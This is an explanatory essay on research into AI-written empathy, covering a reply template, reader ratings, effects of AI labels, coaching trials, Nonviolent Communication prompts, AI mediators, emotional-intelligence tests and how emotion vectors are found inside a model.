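"I'm so sorry (X) that your mum is in hospital (P). It's normal to snap at people when you're frightened (V). You could ring the ward this evening (A), since nurses will often pass on a message (I). One bad phone call doesn't cancel the years before it (R). Do try to get some sleep (A)."

The string is XPVAIRA. `X?` matches the X, `[PV]+` matches PV, and `[XE]?` matches nothing. Then `[AIP]+` matches AI, `[VXER]+` matches R, and the next `[AIP]+` matches the final A. These blocks cover all seven letters. The reply ends before the template's last two blocks, but the researchers also accepted shorter versions of the template that covered the whole reply, so this one counts as a match.

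The simple condolence, "I'm so sorry. That sounds incredibly hard, and what you're feeling is completely valid", is coded as XV. It doesn't match the template, which requires some advice, information or further paraphrasing after the opening. The reply that began by asking whether the shouting is what the mother will remember doesn't match either, because the template doesn't allow a reply to start with that letter.

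| Writer | Replies that match | Share of a matching reply that the template covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo (study 1) | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (study 1) | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 (study 1) | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| Freelancers with a psychology background (study 1) | 40.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o (study 2) | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 (study 2) | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 (study 2) | 59.9% | 81.1% |
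| Reddit commenters (study 2) | 6.4% | 90.3% |

The researchers found the template by searching the data from study 1, which partly explains why it fits that data well. Study 2 is the fairer test, and there the models' figures fall to between 60% and 83%.

The template is also fairly loose. Its two repeating sets, [AIP] and [VXER], include seven of the ten tactics, which can come in almost any order after the opening. Most replies that don't match either open differently or bring in a question, an offer of help or a personal story too early. Matching replies can also have very different content, since the paraphrases refer to what each person wrote. Gueorguieva and colleagues compare the effect to a cliché, which readers may miss the first few times and then notice everywhere.

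### Did the models learn a counsellor's manner?

The two human groups also differed from each other, so these figures alone don't show that the models learned to talk like counsellors rather than like ordinary people. The freelancers' replies matched the template about six times as often as the Reddit comments did. In study 1, the order of tactics from most to least used was nearly the same for the models and the freelancers, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. The correlation between the two human groups was only 0.37.

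But the two human groups differed in much more than education. The freelancers were paid and instructed to write as a close friend and give their best empathetic response. The instructions also suggested identifying the narrator's feelings first. A writer who takes that suggestion will open with a paraphrase, as the template does. The Reddit commenters had no instructions. Many had probably replied because they had been through something similar, and a comment that starts with "I did the same thing to my dad" can't match the template. Readers may also upvote a good story or a blunt verdict as much as a comforting reply.

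Some of the freelancers may have used AI. The researchers discarded a few replies with obvious signs of it, such as pasted formatting, but they were lenient and acknowledge that they may have missed others. If so, the true figure for human writers is below 40%, and the freelancers' replies resemble the models' partly because models wrote some of them. There were also only 27 freelancers, most of whom wrote ten or more replies, so the habits of a few people could have affected the result.

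The coders also changed, from people in study 1 to another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in study 2. Claude's agreement with the human codes averaged 0.70, where 1 is perfect, but was only 0.59 for validation and 0.45 for reappraisal. Coding errors are unlikely to explain why GPT-4o matched the template over ten times as often as the Reddit comments, since Claude coded both. But they make it risky to compare the freelancers' 40% with the commenters' 6%.

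The models also sound only partly like counsellors. Both paraphrase and validate, but counsellors also ask questions, and the framework behind ESConv puts exploring the problem first. The models ask almost no questions and give advice nine times out of ten, so they sound at least as much like advice columnists.

Even if the style did come from professional helpers, the study couldn't show when the models acquired it, because it had no base model for comparison. A base model might answer the same posts as a Reddit commenter would, with a personal story about a father. That would suggest that post-training supplied the template. The prompt could also have contributed, since it included the line "You are a peer supporter" before the post. If training teaches models to play characters, naming a character in the prompt is a good way to make them write like that character.

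### How readers rate the replies

Readers rated the models' replies as more empathetic than the freelancers'. Gueorguieva and colleagues asked 500 people to rate the replies from study 1 for empathy without knowing who had written them. On a five-point scale, the freelancers' replies averaged 3.71, and the three models' averages were between 4.14 and 4.20. Length doesn't explain the gap, because the freelancers averaged 234 words, the same as GPT-4 Turbo and far more than Llama 3.1 (147) or Qwen2.5 (166).

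The researchers suggest that the template explains the high ratings. It may, but readers could also have rated the models' replies highly for their fluency, spelling or evenness of tone. To test this directly, researchers could rewrite some of the replies to break the template, keep everything else the same, and ask new readers to rate both versions.

Other studies have found the same preference. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite two reviews, one of research in psychology and one in medicine. Howcroft and colleagues (2025), who covered medicine, found AI ahead in 13 of 15 studies. Ong and colleagues (2026) pooled 19 comparisons, all of which favoured AI, and put the average advantage at a Hedges' g of 0.54. Apart from a small correction for sample size, this measure is:

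g = (average rating of AI replies − average rating of human replies) / standard deviation of the ratings

The AI replies were therefore rated about half a standard deviation higher. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen AI reply would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time.

The result also depends on which humans the model is compared with. In 2023, Ayers and colleagues compared a chatbot's answers to medical questions with physicians' answers on a Reddit forum. Medical professionals preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations and judged its answers more empathetic. But a doctor answering strangers on a forum may have been trying to be accurate and quick, while the freelancers in the template study had been told to be as empathetic as they could.

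*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants that compared AI replies with selected human ones, including some by trained crisis responders. Participants still rated the AI replies as more compassionate, but they were reading replies to somebody else's experience.

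Nearly all of this evidence comes from single short texts by strangers. This format suits a language model, which can write a paragraph in seconds and doesn't need to know anything beyond the message. A friend, however, may know that the mother and daughter always shout at each other and make up by the weekend, and she can call again the next day. The ratings show that models write better condolences than strangers do, but they don't compare models with the people someone would normally turn to.

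### What happens when readers know

In many of these comparisons, participants didn't know which replies came from a machine. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, separated the effect of a reply's wording from the effect of believing an AI wrote it. Participants described a difficult situation of their own and received a reply written by either a person or an AI. The researchers varied the label independently of the true author, so some people read an AI's reply labeled as human and others read a person's reply labeled as AI. The AI's replies made people feel more heard and better understood, but people rated replies labeled as AI lower, whoever had written them.

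Rubin and colleagues found the same penalty when every reply came from an AI and only the label changed. They also found that the more strongly participants suspected a person of using AI to edit a reply, the less empathetic they thought the reply was. A friend who asks a chatbot to polish a condolence note may therefore seem less empathetic if the recipient suspects it, even if the wording is better.

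Labeling replies as AI-written doesn't always cancel their advantage over human ones. In two of their experiments, Ovsyannikova and colleagues told participants who had written each reply, and the AI's replies still did better.

### Choosing a human anyway

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided whose reply each participant received, but *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) let participants choose. In the first of its four studies, participants imagined a painful event, such as going to tell their father how much they cared about him and finding that he had died in his sleep. They then picked a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or "AI", read it and rated it. The labels were accurate, and participants repeated the process 20 times.

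| Study | Who wrote the human replies | How often participants chose a human | AI's lead in the ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Five undergraduate research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | The same assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | Highly rated online writers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | Online participants, each answering one real situation | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The leads are in points on a seven-point scale, which measured overall quality in study 1 and empathy in the other three. In all four studies, people chose the human more often but rated the AI's replies higher. Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox".

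The AI's lead shrank by almost four-fifths between studies 2 and 3, when better writers replaced the research assistants. Each assistant had written 40 replies, two for each of 20 invented misfortunes, and most people would find it hard to stay sympathetic through that many. Study 3 also used different situations, half of them happy, so the change of writers may not account for the whole drop. But a large part of AI's advantage in such experiments may come from comparing it with people who aren't trying very hard or aren't very good at expressing empathy. In study 4, participants described events from their own lives, and the AI's lead was again modest.

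The preference for humans wasn't overwhelming. In studies 1 and 4, about a quarter of participants chose the AI most of the time. People who choose 20 times may try both the human and the AI out of curiosity, which would pull the average towards 50%. The ratings are also biased, because people rated only the replies they had chosen. In study 3, 13 of the 195 participants never rated the AI, and they may have been the ones who would have disliked it most.

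This is less of a paradox than the name suggests, because people chose whom they wanted to hear from before reading anything, then rated the text itself. Many people would rather have an awkward note from their brother than a beautiful card from a stranger. Similarly, Cameron says in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) that he might accept less skilful empathy from a friend who knows him well. But the humans in these studies were strangers too, so participants preferred a human even when they had no relationship with that person.

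One explanation is that human empathy takes time and effort. A person who spends half an hour on a letter of condolence shows that the recipient is worth half an hour, and a program can't show this. Wenger and colleagues asked participants how much effort had gone into each reply. People felt more heard when they thought the writer had worked hard, but they also thought the AI had worked harder than the humans. Perhaps they answered as though a person had written the AI's text, or perhaps a long, careful paragraph looks like hard work whoever produces it. Either way, the participants didn't judge the replies by the effort they had actually taken.

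Wenger suggests in the same interview that AI empathy may be most valuable when no human is available. At two in the morning, for example, there is often no one else to reply. His experiments did not test this situation, because participants could always choose either deck.

### Customer service

Empathetic wording can also annoy people. "Bots with Empathy", a paper by Han, Yin and Zhang in *MIS Quarterly*, reports three customer service experiments, which included conversations with a working chatbot built on a language model. Customers often reacted badly when a bot acknowledged and mirrored their frustration, according to the University of South Florida's *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions* (2026). The researchers call this psychological reactance, the resentment people feel when something threatens their control or crosses a boundary. Customers then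 saw the bot as less competent and were less satisfied with the service. Empathy from a human agent still helped, the university reports in *When an empathetic chatbot can make things worse* (2026).

These accounts give the direction of the effects but not their size, so they can't show how much a company would lose by having its chatbot apologise. *Bots with Feelings*, an earlier paper on positive emotion, found a similar pattern. In three laboratory experiments, cheerfulness from an AI agent did less to improve customers' evaluations than cheerfulness from a human employee, and the effect depended on the kind of relationship the customer expected.

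The people in these experiments wanted different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the high ratings elsewhere. Wenger's participants had asked for empathy and chosen where it came from. A customer whose parcel is lost wants the parcel and may not have asked for empathy. When a bot says "I share your frustration", it also claims affective empathy, which she has good reason to doubt. A reply that said only "That's two weeks late, so I've refunded you" would make no such claim and might please her more.

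### People learning from models

If models write condolences that strangers like, people might learn from them. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which peer supporters who could use an AI editor that suggested changes wrote more empathetic messages than those who worked alone. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, asked whether people could learn to write more empathetically without help while writing.

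In the "Lend an Ear" trial, 968 people in the United States each had three conversations of about four minutes with GPT-4o, which played someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost a job or a parent. Between conversations, one group received feedback from an AI coach, another watched two short videos by a human expert, a third had both, and a control group had neither.

The coach taught people to encourage the other person to say more, validate emotions and show understanding. It also warned them against giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to themselves and dismissing feelings. GPT-4o scored the conversations on these six habits. The coach raised the average overall score by 0.98 standard deviations, the videos by 0.55, and both together by 1.26. But most individuals didn't change by more than the measurement error. About 22% of the coached group clearly improved, compared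 with 3% of the control group.

GPT-4o both coached people and scored their conversations, so people may simply have learned what it scores highly. Kumar and colleagues therefore asked 150 other people to compare pairs of conversations and say which would make someone feel more heard. These judges agreed with GPT-4o 93% of the time when its scores differed by ten points, but only 51% of the time when they differed by one. Coaching raised scores by an average of 2.9 points. Kumar and colleagues say an outside judge would prefer the coached conversation about two-thirds of the time, but the curve they fitted to the judges' choices gives a figure closer to 58%.

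The trial also compared what people felt with what they wrote. Participants filled in questionnaires about how empathetic they were in general, but their answers explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their scores. They also rated themselves after each conversation. In 87% of these ratings, people said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but GPT-4o judged that only 9% had done so effectively. Kumar and colleagues call it the "silent empathy effect" when people feel for someone but don't manage to express it.

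This may well be true, and it would explain why a few minutes of coaching helped. A friend who says "You just need to move on" usually means well. But the trial relied on people's own reports of what they felt, and people like to think of themselves as caring. Someone who felt very little but reported empathy out of politeness would look the same in the data as someone who felt a great deal but couldn't find the words. The participants were also consoling a character played by a chatbot, and some may have felt less sympathy than they would for a real person.

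### Will people start to sound the same?

Gueorguieva and colleagues worry that as people read more of this writing, they might start to use the template themselves and expect it from their friends, which could reduce the variety in how people comfort each other. Even in their own samples, some human habits, such as saying "Praying for you" or calling a stranger "honey", were so rare that the researchers dropped them from the list of tactics.

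To look for this kind of convergence, Kumar and colleagues first checked whether participants had copied the coach. Only 1.3% of the conversations after coaching contained a complete phrase the coach had recommended, although 26% reused at least three words in a row, such as "it sounds like".

They then measured how much participants' messages resembled each other. For each message, they found the most similar one by another participant in the same situation, using numerical representations of meaning, and calculated:

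novelty = 1 − similarity to the closest message

By the third conversation, novelty was 0.024 lower in the group with both the coach and the videos than in the control group, a small but statistically reliable drop. The videos alone lowered it by 0.015. The coach alone lowered it by 0.011, which could have been chance. The researchers also had four models, including the recent Claude Opus 4.8, play the supporter in the same situations. The models' novelty averaged between 0.18 and 0.20, compared with about 0.44 for a random sample of human conversations. The largest drop after training was about a tenth of the gap between people and models.

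Finally, Kumar and colleagues searched the conversations for the template. Its basic form appeared in about 13% of them and became no more common after coaching. This is limited evidence that coaching didn't make participants sound alike, because the coach discouraged advice, one of the template's main ingredients, and encouraged questions, which the template leaves out. If every coached participant had learned to validate a feeling and then ask an open question, they would all have sounded alike, but hardly any would have matched the template.

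People who are good at comforting others, by this scoring, say more similar things, so some convergence may come with the skill itself. Among human participants, the top-scoring tenth had a novelty of between 0.35 and 0.38, lower than the random sample, even before any training. Some loss of variety may be worthwhile, since responses like "You just need to move on" are part of what disappears.

The experiment took about 20 minutes, so it can't show how years of reading chatbots' replies would change the way someone writes. It also tested only the people who give comfort. Someone used to receiving a paragraph that paraphrases and validates everything they say might come to find a friend's "oh no, I'm coming over" rather cold, but the trial didn't test for this.

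## Can models learn to calm a conflict?

A chatbot consoling one person has to consider only that person's reaction, but in a conflict, a sentence that comforts one side may anger the other. Conciliatory speech is wording that helps keep a disagreement from getting worse. The speaker restates the other side's view to show they have heard it, describes what happened without blaming anyone, says what they need, and asks for something specific. They also hedge with phrases like "I may have this wrong" where an angry person would say "obviously". Some of this overlaps with the empathy template, which also relies on paraphrase and validation.

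Models can easily produce such wording, so the more useful experiments test how it affects readers. The wording might improve the tone of the conversation, make people feel heard, help them reach an agreement, or change their views. Most experiments have found only one or two of these effects.

### Nonviolent Communication

The clinical psychologist Marshall Rosenberg developed a method for teaching conciliatory speech, which he described in *Nonviolent Communication* (Rosenberg, 2015). He drew on the work of Carl Rogers, whose style of therapy ELIZA's DOCTOR script had imitated. The method has four steps: observation, feeling, need and request. A University of New Mexico handout, also titled *Nonviolent Communication*, gives the example of a teacher who sees papers on the floor. She says she feels irritated because she needs order, then asks the class to pick them up.

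Rosenberg also listed ways of speaking that he thought blocked compassion. *Words Like Knives* (2025) uses his list to label conversations. The labels include moral judgements, comparisons that cause guilt or resentment, demands, and talk of what people deserve.

Suppose the woman whose mother is in hospital texts her brother: "You never visit Mum. You're so selfish, and I'm sick of doing everything." The four steps would turn this into something like:

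| Step | Rewritten message |
| --- | --- |
| Observation | "I've been to the hospital every day this week, and you've been once." |
| Feeling | "I'm exhausted, and I feel alone with this." |
| Need | "I need rest and some help." |
| Request | "Could you sit with her on Saturday afternoon?" |

The brother can say yes to Saturday, but if he is called selfish, he can do little except deny it. However, the rewrite leaves out what may have been her main point, her accusation that he is failing in a duty to their mother and leaving his share of the work to his sister. In the new version, the problem is her tiredness, and he is free to refuse, because Nonviolent Communication treats a request that the other person can't refuse as a demand. If he really has been unfair, the calmer message leaves out something true.

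*The Heart of Nonviolent Communication (NVC)*, a page from Rosenberg's publisher, PuddleDancer Press, describes the essence of the method as awareness of the four components rather than the words people use. This makes the method awkward to teach to a language model, which can show what it has learned only in words.

Sun, Xu and Li (2026), in *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints*, put the method into a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Three small open models talked to simulated users who had a grievance, with and without these instructions. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether the simulated user had become more or less hostile. With the most stubborn simulated user, the instructions reduced the share of conversations that escalated from 64.4% to 56.4% for the Llama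 assistant and from 83.8% to 76.4% for the Mistral one, so most still escalated. No people took part, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would have felt heard.

### Rewording messages before they are sent

Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, tested conciliatory wording in online chats about gun regulation in the United States. In October 2022, 1,574 people each chatted with a partner who held a different view. In some chats, one of the two had an assistant built on GPT-3. On every other turn, it offered three new versions of the message that person was about to send. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner could reasonably hold a different view, and one was simply more polite. The writer could send or edit any of these or keep the original, and accepted a suggestion about two-thirds of the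 time.

People whose partners had the assistant rated their conversations about 4 percentage points higher on questions such as whether they felt heard and understood. They also became about 2.5 points more willing to respect people who disagreed with them on gun policy. That increase was about 6 points among those whose chats lasted long enough for four suggestions, but only 44% of participants had chats that long. The people who used the assistant also became more willing to respect their opponents, though they didn't find the conversation any better.

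The assistant improved the tone of conversations and helped people feel heard. It didn't change their views on guns any more than an ordinary chat did. Argyle and colleagues had hoped for this result because they wanted to improve conversations without pushing an opinion. When they contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no lasting effect.

Someone who reads "I can see you care a lot about this issue" may also feel understood when the writer only clicked on the sentence. Chan, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *SpeakSoftly*, tried to avoid this problem in a chat application for couples. When a language model detects an insult, a command or an accusation, the application holds the message back and suggests a change based on Nonviolent Communication. It has no button for accepting the suggestion, so users must rewrite the message themselves or press "skip".

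Chan and colleagues analysed ratings from 31 people who had discussed real disagreements with their partners in timed sessions. On a seven-point scale, the median rating for how well they communicated rose from 5.00 without help to 5.71 when the application suggested new wording, in either a neutral or a friendly tone. A warning alone made no reliable difference. Only the friendly suggestions reliably raised ratings for self-reflection and seeing the partner's side, from 5.17 to 6.00. These gains in tone and understanding were self-reported, and participants could see which kind of help they were getting. Those who also used the application during real arguments at home found the neutral version more practical. One said they might not have the patience to read a long text in the middle of a fight.

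Other systems let people practise before a conflict starts. Chan and colleagues mention Rehearsal and ConflictLens, which give people invented conflicts to work through, but doubt that people can use what they have practised once they are angry. The "Lend an Ear" trial doesn't show whether they can, because its participants practised comforting someone they had no quarrel with.

### Models as mediators

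A mediator talks to both sides and helps them find a settlement. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people each played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. GPT-4o played the buyer, who claimed to have received the wrong jersey. The sellers were told that the buyer had misread the listing, and that each side had posted a bad review of the other. GPT-5 mediated some disputes, an untrained person mediated others, and the rest had no mediator.

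| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 55 | 47.3% |
| Untrained person | 50 | 58.0% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |

The differences in the table could easily be due to chance, so the experiment didn't show that AI mediation helps people reach agreement. The sellers' tone did improve after GPT-5's messages, with negative emotion falling from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while human mediators produced no reliable change. GPT-5 also suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. In disputes where the two sides cared about different things, GPT-5 seemed to help them find deals that were better for both, but this result fell just short of statistical significance.

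Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the emotions in the sellers' messages. When Hale and Gratch compared its scores with people's judgements, the correlation was 0.58 for anger but only 0.10 for sadness and 0.03 for fear. The negative emotion score is the sum of all three, so two of its components barely track people's judgements.

A mediator can calm people down without knowing what upset them. *CC-Mediation* (2026) tested whether six models could find the turn in a cross-cultural conversation that contained the conflict. They succeeded between 11.3% and 35.8% of the time, compared with about 16.7% for random guessing. The models included older and smaller ones, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so current ones may do better. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) tested models on online flame wars with simulated users and also found uneven ability, with GPT and Claude models ahead of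 open ones.

Wider access to mediation is a better argument for these systems than superior skill. Mediators often have no time to prepare each side before a session. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 mediators, in which 34% had no substantive conversation beforehand in civil cases and 61% had none in family cases. The paper describes a system that holds this conversation. In two experiments, people who used it reported feeling about as well prepared as those who had spoken to a professional. This doesn't show that they reached better settlements.

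### Can calm speech favour one side?

In one of its proposals for the jersey dispute, GPT-5 suggested that the buyer return the jersey for a refund and pay the postage, and that both sides post neutral updates to their reviews. This is a sensible compromise if nobody knows who was at fault. But if the seller sent the wrong jersey, the buyer would have to pay for the seller's mistake and soften an accurate review.

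Critics of Nonviolent Communication have made a similar objection for years. Real Social Skills' *Short version of the problem with Nonviolent Communication (NVC)* argues that people who use the method often judge how someone speaks more than what they say. It also argues that people need to be able to decide that someone is hurting them and set boundaries, even if this upsets the other person. A wife who has learned to treat her husband's displeasure as a sign that she spoke badly will find this harder. The blog post *Tone-Policing and Nonviolent Communication* (2015) discusses "tone policing", which means responding to the anger in a complaint about oppression while ignoring the complaint. The person with less power usually has more to be angry about, so a rule that both sides must stay calm burdens them more.

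The same problem appears in the instructions for AI systems. In their system prompt, Sun and colleagues instruct the model not to frame people as right or wrong and never to encourage "calling out" others. An employee whose manager has been stealing wages might therefore get sympathy and a suggestion to reflect, when she needs to hear that the theft is wrong and that she can report it. The prompt mentions differences in power, but as a reason to be careful about confrontation. SpeakSoftly treats accusations as verbal aggression, so it could hold back "You lied to me about the money" even if it were true. Before building the application, Chan and colleagues interviewed people who had tried such techniques on their own and who described "swallowing grievances" to seem calm.

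Rosenberg didn't claim that his method was free of values. The foreword to his book quotes him as saying that he and others were trying to live "a different value system". He also included chapters on expressing anger fully and on using force to protect people, so he did not simply ask people to keep quiet. Defenders of mediation add that the parties can still reject a settlement, and that a good mediator lets them express anger. Hale and Gratch cite a survey in which most professional mediators encouraged people to express their emotions freely. Argyle and colleagues worried about overvaluing civility, so they defined a good conversation as one in which people felt understood and respected.

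The defenders are right that a calm message can contain a serious complaint. The sister can tell her brother that he has visited once and that she thinks this is unfair, and he may be more likely to read to the end. The defenders' reply is weaker when one person can't safely walk away or has no power to make the other listen. Even some supporters have doubts about the method's political use. In Tikkun's *Can the Social Order Be Transformed through Personal Practice*, a sympathetic writer says Rosenberg's large hopes for social change seem to have shrunk to the idea that individual practice will be enough.

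### Do minority views survive in an AI-written compromise?

The best evidence on this comes from the Habermas Machine, a system that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

People in the United Kingdom, in groups of about five, each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted many possible group statements, and a reward model predicted how each member would rank them. The system then simulated an election in which every member had an equal vote, which took account of disagreements that ordinary preference training hides. After participants ranked several statements, they criticised the winner and the system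 wrote revised versions.

In a separate comparison, Tessler and colleagues paid participants to act as mediators and write their own statements. Group members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators weren't professionals, and this comparison left out the round of criticism.

People's views changed after they deliberated with the Habermas Machine, unlike with the rephrasing assistant. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average after deliberation, but it didn't change in groups that only read and rated each other's opinions. The AI may not have been essential, because views converged in a similar way when the group preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's.

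To see how much weight the statements gave to the minority, the researchers used numerical representations of the text to place every opinion and statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree". They then estimated a weight, w:

position of statement = w × minority position + (1 − w) × majority position

Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and w was 0.29 for the first statements. It rose to 0.36 after the criticism. If the minority stands at −1 and the majority at +1, the statement moves from 0.42 to 0.28. This is still on the majority's side, but the minority has more influence than its share of the group. However, outside readers saw no significant difference between the machine's statements and the human mediators' in whether they included the minority view.

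Minority views survived better in the statements than among the participants. In rounds that began with disagreement, the majority grew 29% to 32% of the time and the minority grew 20% to 26%. Some people may have heard a good argument, and others may have gone along with the group. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that people changed their views because they saw more statements that leaned towards the majority. They also point out that someone can endorse a group statement as a fair account of a disagreement without giving up their own view.

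Giving everyone in a group an equal vote doesn't help people outside it. Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. This policy would have favoured asylum seekers, but a sample like this would include very few of them, if any.

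## Do the empathetic words follow from a grasp of the person's situation?

High ratings don't show that a model has understood anything about the person it is answering. A better test is to swap who shouted in the hospital message. Nearly every word can stay the same, but a reply about guilt no longer fits.

A model should also respond well to situations that are absent from its training text, since otherwise it may be repeating somebody else's answer. Finally, the model should have an internal representation of the situation that affects its reply, so that the reply changes when researchers alter that representation. A program could meet all these conditions without feeling anything.

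### Tests of emotional intelligence

Psychologists have tests of how well people understand emotions. In one question, Alfonso's unpleasant supervisor has just left the company, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times.

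| Test | What the test-taker does | Models | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STEM | Picks the best action for someone in a bad situation | 78% | 52% |
| STEU | Names a likely emotion or its likely cause | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Names the two emotions in a longer story | 85% | 67% |
| GECo Regulation | Picks helpful thoughts after a setback at work | 86% | 56% |
| GECo Management | Picks a way to deal with a colleague's emotion | 75% | 45% |

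The models averaged 81% and the people 56%. The human scores come from the studies that first validated the tests, mostly on students and online workers.

An answer is correct here if it agrees with experts or with a psychological theory. In one GECo Management question, a colleague who has lost his job starts crying ten minutes before your meeting. You can listen and risk being late, cancel the meeting, put him off, bring him along, or start discussing the handover of his projects. A theory of conflict management determines the right choice. Someone who picks another option may know less about emotions, or may just prefer to treat a colleague differently. The GECo Regulation questions ask what "you" would think when your boss is unfair. A model has no boss, so a high score shows that it can identify the thoughts psychologists recommend.

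*Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) found a smaller lead. GPT-4o scored 80% on the STEU, compared with 71% for psychology students in Sydney. The study also used the Strange Stories test, in which readers work out what characters believe and intend in stories about misunderstandings, double bluffs, white lies and persuasion. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all got perfect scores. Williams and Rosman conclude that the models beat humans, but the human comparison groups on this test were children aged 5 to 12. The perfect scores show that the models could follow these stories, but most adults would expect to follow them too.

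The same models had uneven results when asked to identify the emotion in a pair of eyes. GPT-4o recognised all the sad and surprised eyes but only half the frightened ones, and Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised only 6% of the happy ones. This may be a failure of vision more than of understanding, but it shows that a model that does well on written stories doesn't necessarily read faces well.

Williams and Rosman also gave the models a questionnaire about their own empathy. GPT-4o scored highest among the models with 14 points, while psychology students averaged about 44. They treat the gap as evidence that models have less affective empathy. However, five of the eleven models scored zero, including Microsoft's Copilot, which got 59% on the STEU. Developers often train assistants to deny having feelings, so the scores may reflect that training.

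### Had the models seen the questions before?

The full lists of STEM, STEU and GEMOK-Blends questions are publicly available online, so they may be in the models' training text. If so, a model could score well by recalling the answers.

Recall probably doesn't explain all of the models' lead. The questions on the GECo Regulation test are copyrighted, so Schlegel and colleagues could print only summaries of them. Yet the models led by 30 percentage points on that test, compared with 18 on both the STEU and GEMOK-Blends. This is suggestive at best, since someone may have posted the questions anyway and different groups of people took the tests.

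Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write 105 new scenarios, with answers, for the five tests. When 434 people compared these with the originals, only 12% of the new scenarios scored 5 or more for similarity to any original, on a scale from 1 to 7, so ChatGPT-4 was mostly not paraphrasing. Another 467 people took an original test and its new version. Their average scores were almost the same, 62% and 63%.

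Scores on some individual tests differed much more than the averages, though. People got 93% on ChatGPT-4's version of the STEM and 69% on the original, which suggests that the new questions were too obvious. They got 47% on its version of GEMOK-Blends and 68% on the original. They also found the new GEMOK-Blends questions less clear, so some of the "correct" answers may have been debatable. ChatGPT-4 had just worked through the original tests and received corrections, so writing similar questions was easier than it sounds. New questions written by people after a model's training ended would be a better check.

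The six models also tended to get the same questions right and wrong, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Models from different companies may have learned the same conventional view of emotions from largely the same text.

Multiple-choice tests also include an instruction to identify an emotion and a short list of options. A model gets neither when someone writes to it about their mother. To find out whether it uses its knowledge of emotions in ordinary conversation, researchers have to look at what happens inside it.

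### How Anthropic found its emotion vectors

Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the 2026 study that also argued that tracking emotions helps a model predict text. The researchers followed five steps to look for an emotion vector for each of many emotions. An emotion vector is a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the concept of that emotion.

1. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless".
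2. They had Claude write 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice. That makes 1,200 stories per emotion and about 205,000 in all. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so Claude had to convey guilt, for example, through what a character did, said and thought.
3. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers for each token. For each story they averaged these lists from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
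4. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. What remained was whatever distinguished the guilty stories, for example, from the rest.
5. They recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral conversations and removed its main patterns of variation from the vectors, because these patterns had nothing to do with emotion.

The fourth step can be written like this:

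guilty vector = average activity in guilty stories − average activity across all emotions

The researchers compare the model's activity with the vector to see whether an emotion concept is active in a new text. One measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. Suppose a model's activity consisted of two numbers, averaging (3, 1) in guilty stories and (1, 1) across all emotions. The guilty vector would be the difference, (2, 0). If a new message produced the activity (3, 4), its cosine similarity with the vector would be (3×2 + 4×0) / (5×2), or 0.6. Real vectors have far more numbers, but the calculation is the same.

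The researchers then tried twelve messages that imply an emotion without naming it. A message from a user who had forgotten their mother's birthday, and whose mother found out they had been at a party, activated the "guilty" vector. One from a user whose dog had died that morning activated the "sad" vector. The hospital message is similar, so a vector for guilt could plausibly respond to the shouting even though the word "guilty" never appears.

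### Could word associations explain this?

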